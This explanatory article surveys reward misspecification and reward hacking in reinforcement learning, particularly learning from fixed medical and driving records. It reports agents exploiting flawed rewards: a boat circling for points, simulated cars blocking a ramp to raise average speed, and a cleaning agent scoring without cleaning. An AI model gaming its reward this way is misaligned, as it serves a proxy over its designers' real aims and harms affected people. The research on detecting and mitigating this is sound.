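# Reward misspecification when learning from limited offline data

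## Rewards, policies and learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Programs have learned to play Go and Atari games this way, and engineers use the same methods to train robots and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models.

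The designer of a learning program has to choose a formula for its reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the formula omits something the designer cares about or strikes the wrong balance between two goals, so that the highest-scoring behaviour may be behaviour the designer does not want. Engineers usually deal with this by running the program, watching what it does and adjusting the formula. They cannot do this when the program has to learn from a fixed set of past records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, because nobody sees the new behaviour until the learning is over. However, the records often show how competent people behaved, which is evidence about what a good reward would look like.

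### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position or a patient's condition. An action a is something the decision-maker can do in that state. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s,a) is the immediate reward.

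"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. This is a strong assumption in a hospital, where doctors see things at the bedside that are never recorded in the chart. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a variant with partly hidden states for such cases.

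A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Following a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the discounted return is the sum of those rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as one now, and the total weight on all steps is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value function is the average discounted return from a given starting state:

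V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

Averaging this over the possible starting states gives the policy's overall value, V(π). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

It also helps to know where a policy spends its time. The visitation distribution measures how often π reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

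The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. From the two definitions it follows that

V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_(s,a) d^π(s,a) R(s,a)

The visitation distribution d^π depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. Anyone who knows d^π can therefore evaluate the policy under a different reward without running it again.

### Rewards built from features

Writing down a separate reward for every state and action is hopeless for a task like driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a shorter description. They choose k features, each a number between 0 and 1 that measures one thing a driver might care about: whether the car has just hit another, whether it is in the middle lane. The features form a vector φ(s,a), and a vector of weights w fixes how much each one counts. The reward is then linear:

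R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a)

Substituting this into the value of a policy gives

V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t) ] = w·E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The middle step moves w outside the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. The policy affects its value only through μ(π).

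In an invented driving example with two features, speed and tailgating, a patient policy has feature expectations (60, 2) and a pushy one has (80, 20). With weights (1, −2), the patient policy has a value of 60 − 4 = 56 and the pushy one has a value of 80 − 40 = 40. With weights (1, −0.5), the values are 59 and 70, so the pushy policy ranks higher.

Feature expectations have two properties that make them useful when the weights are unknown. One is that records suffice to estimate them. Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory of an expert and average over trajectories, which requires neither a reward nor a model of the environment. (This works for the policy that generated the trajectories. For a new policy there are no trajectories to average.) The other is a bound: two policies with similar feature expectations have similar values under every weight vector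 of moderate length, because

|w·μ(π₁) − w·μ(π₂)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)‖

So a program that matches an expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert, even if w remains unknown. The argument depends on φ containing the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features cannot express part of the true reward, their method may fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest size of that part.

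### Intended, specified and learned rewards

The letter R can stand for three different functions. The intended reward is the one that would rank behaviours as the designer does. It is usually unknown, sometimes even to someone who is good at the task. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but would not trust themselves to write a reward function for driving well. They add that the true reward may be "personal happiness", which a program cannot use because it needs a formula in terms of lanes and distances.

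The specified reward is the formula the designer writes down. A learned reward is one that an algorithm estimates from evidence about what people want. The evidence may be demonstrations (records of someone doing the task well, though not always optimally), comparisons in which people pick the better of two behaviours, or labels on individual outcomes.

From here on, reward misspecification means a difference between the specified and the intended reward that changes which behaviour is best. Many differences do not change this. For example, the ranking of policies stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same constant is added to the reward at every step of an unending task. In the driving example, suppose that the intended weights are (1, −2) and that only the two policies are available. A designer who writes (1, −1.5) instead still gets the patient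 driver. The choice changes only when the penalty for tailgating drops below about 1.1.

Regret measures the damage. It is the intended reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one:

regret(π) = V_int(π*) − V_int(π)

Here V_int is value under the intended reward, and π* is the policy that maximises it. If the designer writes (1, −0.5) and the learner duly returns the pushy policy, the regret is 56 − 40 = 16, even though the specified reward puts that policy 11 points ahead. (Chen and colleagues keep the word "regret" for the running total that a program loses while it is still learning; with a fixed dataset the loss that counts is that of the finished policy.)

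Calculating regret requires the intended reward, which is missing in practice. Much of the theory sets this difficulty aside. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner knows the reward function in advance, which is sensible because they are studying how much data learning needs. But guarantees proved under this assumption concern the reward the learner received, and they extend to the designer's aims only if that reward captures them.

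### Learning without trying anything out

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, as learning the best policy possible from a static set of transitions, without interacting with the environment. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It may be unknown, and it may be a mixture, as when many doctors with different habits contribute to one database. The rewards may also be unreliable, because they are not always recorded directly. A hospital log, for example, contains drug doses, blood pressures and deaths, and the designer later turns these into rewards.

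Medicine is the clearest case for learning from a fixed dataset. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not let a partly trained one do so. A good simulator would avoid this problem if one existed. But Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, a simulator has to model human biology and psychology, which is hard to do accurately.

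*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) argues for training before deployment partly because free experimentation on the road leads to high-speed collisions. There is already a large stock of old data to train on, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) mentions recordings of human driving and hospital logs such as MIMIC-III, a critical-care dataset. The case for using old data is more mixed for robots, since Levine and colleagues concede that a robot arm can often practise on its own. They still argue for reusing data because each skill would otherwise need practice in many different kitchens. A robot that has already made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may have most of the data it needs to make one with onions and carrots.

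The restriction to a fixed dataset often extends to testing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* includes a review of 50 health-care studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policy in a prospective human trial and two used a simulated environment. The other 45 used only historical data, so a fault in the reward could have passed through both training and evaluation without anyone seeing the policy act.

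A policy that improves on the records must at some point do something different from them. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions: what would have happened if the doctor had given less fluid? The new policy then reaches states and takes actions in proportions that differ from those in the data, and this mismatch is distribution shift. Coverage is the extent to which the data nonetheless contain what the new policy would visit. A common measure compares the policy's visitation distribution with the share d^D(s,a) of records that show each state and action:

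C(π) = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

Suppose a new policy π spends 10% of its discounted time on a treatment that makes up 0.1% of the records. The ratio for that treatment is 100, so C(π) = 100 if no other ratio is larger. C(π) would be infinite if the treatment never occurred in the data, and 1 if the records came from π itself.

Good coverage of every possible policy is a demanding requirement. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree of decisions in which each path is a separate policy. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and the worst ratio is at least that large for any dataset. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require only that the data cover one good policy. This is much more realistic, but it requires an algorithm that is not misled in regions the data leave out.

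Two methods start from the recorded behaviour and need no specified reward. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator by using supervised learning to predict the action they took in each state. Small errors can accumulate because one wrong action may lead to states the demonstrator never encountered. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

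Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator was trying to maximise it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a policy that does well under the inferred reward, including in situations where there is no recorded action to copy.

### Pessimism

When an algorithm does learn from a reward, it can overestimate the value of actions that appear rarely in the dataset. Suppose there is one state with two actions. Action A has 1,000 records with a mean reward of 0.70, and action B has 2 records with a mean of 1.0. An algorithm that picks the action with the higher mean will choose B based on only two observations. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and B actually succeeds half the time, both of its records will be successes in one dataset out of four.

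Pessimism means scoring poorly covered actions low. A simple version subtracts 1/√n from the mean of an action with n records:

| Action | Records | Mean reward | Penalty 1/√n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The choice changes to A. Ten records with a mean of 1.0 would give B a score of 0.68, just enough to win.

Adding data does not remove the problem if some actions remain poorly covered. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one action has a true mean of 1 and the other a true mean of 0, both with random noise, and every record but one is of the better action. Choosing the action with the higher observed mean loses at least 0.075 on average, however large the dataset, because the estimate for the worse action still depends on a single noisy record.

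Rashidinejad and colleagues derive their penalty from a standard statistical bound. It also shrinks as 1/√n, with a multiplier that depends on the number of actions and on how much confidence the designer wants. The score is then a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true mean exceeds with high probability. If all the bounds hold, the true mean of the chosen action is at least its score, which is at least the best action's score because the algorithm picks the action with the highest score. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true mean and its score. That gap is small when the best action has many records, even if the data cover the other actions badly. If the best action is rare in the data, the algorithm may well miss it.

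Problems with many states require the same caution about state-action pairs. Some algorithms lower the estimated value of pairs that are rare in the dataset, some plan in a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment, and others keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy.

The designer has to choose how large to make the penalty. With no penalty, the algorithm picks the action with the highest mean reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that as the penalty grows without limit, the algorithm picks the most common action in the records. For a single state, this amounts to imitation, and the rewards no longer influence the choice.

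At ordinary settings they have a great deal of data, and the penalty corrects only for a shortage of records. If B also has 1,000 records, and its mean of 1.0 comes from a flaw in the specified reward, the penalty lowers both actions' scores by 0.03, and B still scores higher, at 0.97 to 0.67.

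## How a specified reward comes apart from the behaviour its designer wants

In an invented example, a hospital wants a policy for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. Researchers have studied the same decision with real records. Early weaning leads to an average of 3 days of ventilation and a 0.30 chance of reintubation, which is having to put the patient back on the machine. The clinicians' usual practice leads to an average of 5 days and a 0.10 chance. The designer sets a penalty of 1 for each day and a larger penalty for each reintubation, and the policy with the lower expected total penalty ranks higher.

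| Cost of a reintubation | Early weaning | Usual practice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.5 | 5 + 0.10 × 5 = 5.5 | Early weaning |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 15 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Usual practice |

The choice flips at 10 because early weaning saves 2 days and causes 0.2 extra reintubations, which is one extra reintubation for every 10 days saved. The medical facts are the same in every row. If the designer writes 5 but means 15, a learner with perfect knowledge of both policies will still wean early, with a regret of 1 under the intended value.

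The size of an error in the weight is a poor predictor of the regret it causes. A designer who intends a weight of 50 but writes 12 still gets the right policy. One who intends 11 but writes 9 gets the wrong policy, though the regret is only 0.2. The worst case is intending 50 and writing 9, which gives a regret of 8.

A toy driving reward in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) assigns seemingly reasonable values to three outcomes: 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the chance of a crash, driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever 10(1 − p) − 50p is positive, which is true for any p below one in six. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommends calculating such break-even points, which it calls indifference points, and comparing them with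 the risks people actually accept.

### Kinds of error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors into three types, and the ventilator reward could contain any of them. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when the designer writes 5 instead of 15.

An ontological error is a wrong measure of the right concept. A designer who wants patients to recover might reward normal blood-oxygen readings, but a ventilator can keep those readings normal in a patient who is not recovering. An error of scope means measuring the right thing over too narrow a range. If the reward penalises only reintubations within 24 hours, there is no penalty when a patient needs reintubation on the second day. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes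 congestion onto local streets.

An omitted constraint is a requirement that the designer never wrote down, perhaps because the clinicians always respected it. The ventilator reward, for instance, has no term for how heavily patients are sedated. Pan and colleagues treat omissions as ontological errors, but separating them is useful because their effect is easier to predict. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses a model in which several attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the specified reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

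The obvious remedy is to add what the reward leaves out. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent (a learning program that acts in an environment) earned its reward from a cheap sensor in a small simulated world, and found two ways to score well without cleaning. A hard limit on an additional cost signal guarantees a minimum level of real performance, if the designer knows what to limit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only replace the difficulty of specifying the reward with that of specifying the constraints.

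Designers can also count the same thing twice, an error on Knox and colleagues' list of checks. If the ventilator reward subtracted 1 per day and another 1 per day for the hospital bill, the break-even penalty for a reintubation would rise from 10 to 20. A designer who had correctly chosen a penalty of 15 would now get early weaning.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Researchers often call a specified reward a proxy because it stands in for the intended reward. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies in four simulators. They also wrote the intended rewards, so they could train an agent on a proxy and score it on the intended reward.

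In the traffic simulator, a policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, the policy raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a five-stage scale each day, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The glucose policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river.

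The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the intended reward fell as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the specified reward | Type | Intended reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
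| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

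The clearest case is rewarding self-driving cars for average speed instead of commute time. With small networks, the cars merged onto the highway and slowed other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp never completed their commutes. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before visible signs of infection appeared. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging.

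The glucose case shows that the intended reward depends on whose wishes count. Pan and colleagues based theirs on the wishes of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks lowered the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but swapped the two rewards, making health the intended reward and cost the specified one.

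Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the specified and intended rewards over 30 runs of each policy. It was positive in most cases, including some in which the intended reward fell, so a weak relationship between the two rewards does not explain most of these failures. The behaviour of small networks also did little to predict the failures. The team tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of the three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

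These agents were small by later standards, but recent theory supports the same conclusion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent does great harm by maximising an imperfect reward unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a reward containing little information can improve on present performance.

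### Rewarding steps along the way

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take very long to learn. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The reward function in one of these papers penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

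*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known early case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, their agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

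DeepMind (2020) explains the result as shaping that changed the optimal policy. A safer form of shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run these payments add up to

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0)

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. The total depends only on where the agent started, so going round in circles gains nothing. The targets in the boat race paid out again on every lap.

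Even a small bonus added to the reward can make an agent's behaviour much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 and reaches a goal state with a large reward, say 100. It then returns to the common state and is stuck there for a long time, say 100 steps, so a full cycle earns about 1 per step.

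Suppose a designer rewards the intermediate state with 5 because it leads to the goal. An agent can then earn 5 per step by staying there forever, but under the intended reward this earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a simple task.

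The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right optimal policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

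One participant in a study by Booth and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for being both. Each number seems sensible on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step there and might become thirsty on the way to the food. In the study, 83% of participants judged how good each state was in isolation, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

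The participants also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. In the easier layout, 22 participants had valid rewards and had tried several. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with one such algorithm, while the final reward scored 1,031.

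Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. For each discount factor, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward's success in one setting barely predicted its success in the other. The study covers only one task, but it was a very simple one, with four numbers for the designer to choose.

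Muslimani and colleagues offer a way to check a reward without training. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and a score measures how well the reward's rankings agree with the person's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so agreement on 8 pairs out of 10 gives 0.6. In a test with 11 practitioners on the same food-and-water task, access to this score raised the success rate at choosing a good reward by 41%.

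Designers still commonly choose rewards by trial and error, and language models now do some of this work. *RDA* (2026) describes an earlier system, Eureka, in which a language model proposes rewards, trains an agent on each, then keeps and revises the best ones. According to *RDA*, Eureka often produces misaligned rewards because it relies on summary statistics and doesn't use observations of the agent's behaviour. The system in *RDA* adds a model that can interpret images.

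### Why a good measure fails once an agent optimises it

A reward function can rank behaviours in the same order as people for every behaviour they have ranked, and optimising it can still lead to a bad one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically.

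One can treat each policy's visitation distribution as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the specified reward moves the point in that reward's direction. If the angle between the specified and intended rewards is less than 90°, the intended value rises too. But when the point reaches a face of the polytope, it can only move along that face, which may lower the intended value.

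In a driving example with two features, speed x and comfort y, the possible feature expectations are those with x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 6 and 2x + y ≤ 10. The intended reward is x + y, but the designer leaves out comfort and specifies the reward as x. Training starts at (3, 3).

| Stage of training | Point (x, y) | Specified value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Reaches the edge | (3.5, 3) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
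| End | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

At first the policy gets faster without losing comfort. Once it reaches the edge, each extra unit of speed reduces comfort by two units. The highest achievable intended value is 8, at (2, 6). As speed increases further, the specified value keeps rising while the intended value falls below its starting level. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this phase overoptimisation.

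Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the value of the intended reward can start to fall. The designer does not know the intended reward but supplies θ, the largest possible angle between it and the specified reward. If the specified reward is scaled to length 1, a step at an angle ψ to it raises the specified value by cos ψ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the intended reward is at an angle ψ + θ to the step, and its value falls if that angle exceeds 90°, which happens when cos ψ is less than sin θ. The rule therefore stops training as soon as the gain in specified value per unit of distance drops below sin θ.

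In the driving example, the true angle between the two rewards is 45°, so the threshold for stopping is sin 45°, or 0.71. The specified value rises by 1 per unit of distance until the policy reaches the edge. Along the edge, it rises by 1.5 over a distance of 3.35, or 0.45 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the intended value of 6.5. If the designer had been overconfident and estimated the angle θ at 20°, the threshold would have been 0.34, and training would have continued to the bad corner.

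Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings, the intended value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is little evidence of how often rewards written by people fail. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops training when the value under at least one reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even though the value under the intended reward might well have kept rising.

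### Correlated proxies

Some definitions of a bad proxy are too broad to be very useful. One from 2022, for example, calls two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the policy an agent actually learns will be harmful.

Laidlaw and colleagues define both correlated proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A specified reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less of the intended reward than the base policy does. Average speed is a good proxy for commute time among human drivers because they hardly ever park on a ramp. The correlation no longer holds once an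 agent does.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how different its visits are from those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ_(s,a) d^π(s,a) × [d^π(s,a) / d^base(s,a)] − 1

If the base policy is the behaviour policy, the ratio in brackets is the one used earlier to measure coverage. Here the formula averages it over the new policy's visits instead of taking the maximum. Let G_spec and G_int be the new policy's gains over the base policy in average reward per step, under the specified and intended rewards. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

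G_int ≥ (1/r) × [G_spec − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Suppose r = 0.8. A policy with G_spec = 0.8 and χ² = 1 is certain to improve the intended reward by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. Another policy has a higher specified gain of 1.0 but differs more from the base policy, with χ² = 4. Its bound is (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so it may be worse than the base policy. A policy that does things the base policy never does has no guarantee.

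This suggests training on the specified reward minus a penalty that grows with χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in the simulators Pan and colleagues had used. The figures below are median intended values over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Specified reward only | With penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
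| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the specified reward alone performed very badly in all three simulators. With the penalty, agents achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about 11% in the COVID simulator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the COVID base policy imitates strategies governments used during the pandemic. A much better policy would presumably have to depart from those strategies further than the penalty allows.

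Applying the penalty to the states a policy visits matters because small changes in action can lead to very different states. Giving slightly less insulin every five minutes, for example, can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over a day. A more common method penalises differences in the actions a policy chooses in each state, but it produced no improvement on the base policy in the COVID and glucose simulators.

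These agents could still practise in a simulator, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline algorithms would also prevent reward hacking. They also report results for the penalty strength that performed best on the intended reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer could not choose the penalty strength this way in practice.

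Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best under the worst reward with the given correlation. This gives a slightly tighter guarantee. For the first policy in the numerical example, the minimum gain is 0.28 instead of 0.25. In their experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and remained competitive on the intended reward. The new method still requires a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They picked values between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment.

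A second version assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out implausible rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features make the policy most vulnerable. But its advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features missing from the specified reward, such as the political damage from a lockdown.

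## What changes when no new data can be collected

Researchers found the failures in the previous section by running the policies. OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat circling, and Pan and colleagues could score their agents on an intended reward they had written. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old charts can do neither. Until the policy treats its first patient, all the evidence about it comes from records of clinicians' decisions.

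### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. Patient records cannot show this directly because, as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) points out, they contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received.

Importance sampling gets round this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If π is the new policy and β is the behaviour policy, a patient's weight is

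ρ = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / β(a_t|s_t)

For example, if the policy π was twice as likely as the clinicians to choose the recorded action at each of three steps, the patient's weight ρ is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The estimated value of π is the average of ρG over all patients, where G is a patient's discounted return. This estimate is correct on average if the clinicians' policy β is known and the clinicians have some chance of taking any action that π might take.

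A few very large weights can dominate the importance sampling average, though. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied importance sampling to hospital records and got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but introduces some bias. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) calls weighted importance sampling one of the fundamental approaches to off-policy evaluation.

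The effective sample size shows how much data the estimate really uses:

N_eff = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

The effective sample size, N_eff, is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. If 121 patients each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, N_eff is 221²/10,121, or about 4.8.

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in a given state. A patient's weight then drops to zero as soon as the clinician chooses a different action. Suppose there are 1,000 records with 20 decisions each, and clinicians take the new policy's action with the same probability at every step.

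| Agreement at each step | Chance of agreeing on all 20 | Expected matching records |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.358 | 358 |
| 90% | 0.122 | 122 |
| 80% | 0.012 | 12 |
| 70% | 0.0008 | 0.8 |

At 90%, every matching record has the same weight, so N_eff is also about 122. At 70%, the chance that no record matches is about 45%. The method therefore works best for policies that barely differ from current practice, and these have the least room to improve on it.

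Real data can be worse than this. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, so N_eff could be no higher than 25. Those patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay includes fewer decisions on which the policy and the clinicians could differ. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

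### Testing a policy with the reward that trained it

The return G in these formulas comes from the specified reward, so even a perfect evaluation would show only how much of that reward the policy will earn, not whether it is the right reward.

If the ventilator designer wrote 5 in the reward but meant 15, off-policy evaluation would favour early weaning even with unlimited data, because it would use the same 5. Collecting more records would only make the designer more confident in the wrong answer.

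Recent sepsis papers still report results in this form. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an average reward of −5.33 for its learned policy in simulated treatment, compared with −5.59 for clinicians and −8.27 for random actions. The 0.26 improvement over clinicians would benefit patients only if the simulator predicts their responses correctly and the reward measures what they need. That reward includes a discount factor, which the paper sets at 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its value. If this gives too little weight to later outcomes, a test that uses the same discount factor will not show it.

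It helps to score the policy on an outcome the reward left out, such as deaths if the reward uses only blood tests. It also helps to change only the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains the same algorithm, with the same settings, on rewards based on mortality, on organ failure and lactate, on an early-warning score, and on clinical notes. Any differences between the resulting policies should be due to the reward, though they do not show which reward is right.

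### Reward errors and value errors

A learner can go wrong even if its reward is perfect. Many offline algorithms estimate Q(s,a), the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. They repeatedly move this estimate towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Taking the maximum over estimated action values tends to select actions the algorithm has overestimated, and the error then spreads to earlier states. An online agent would try the overrated action, receive less than predicted and correct its estimate, but with a fixed dataset the error remains. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that this happens even when an optimal policy produced the data.

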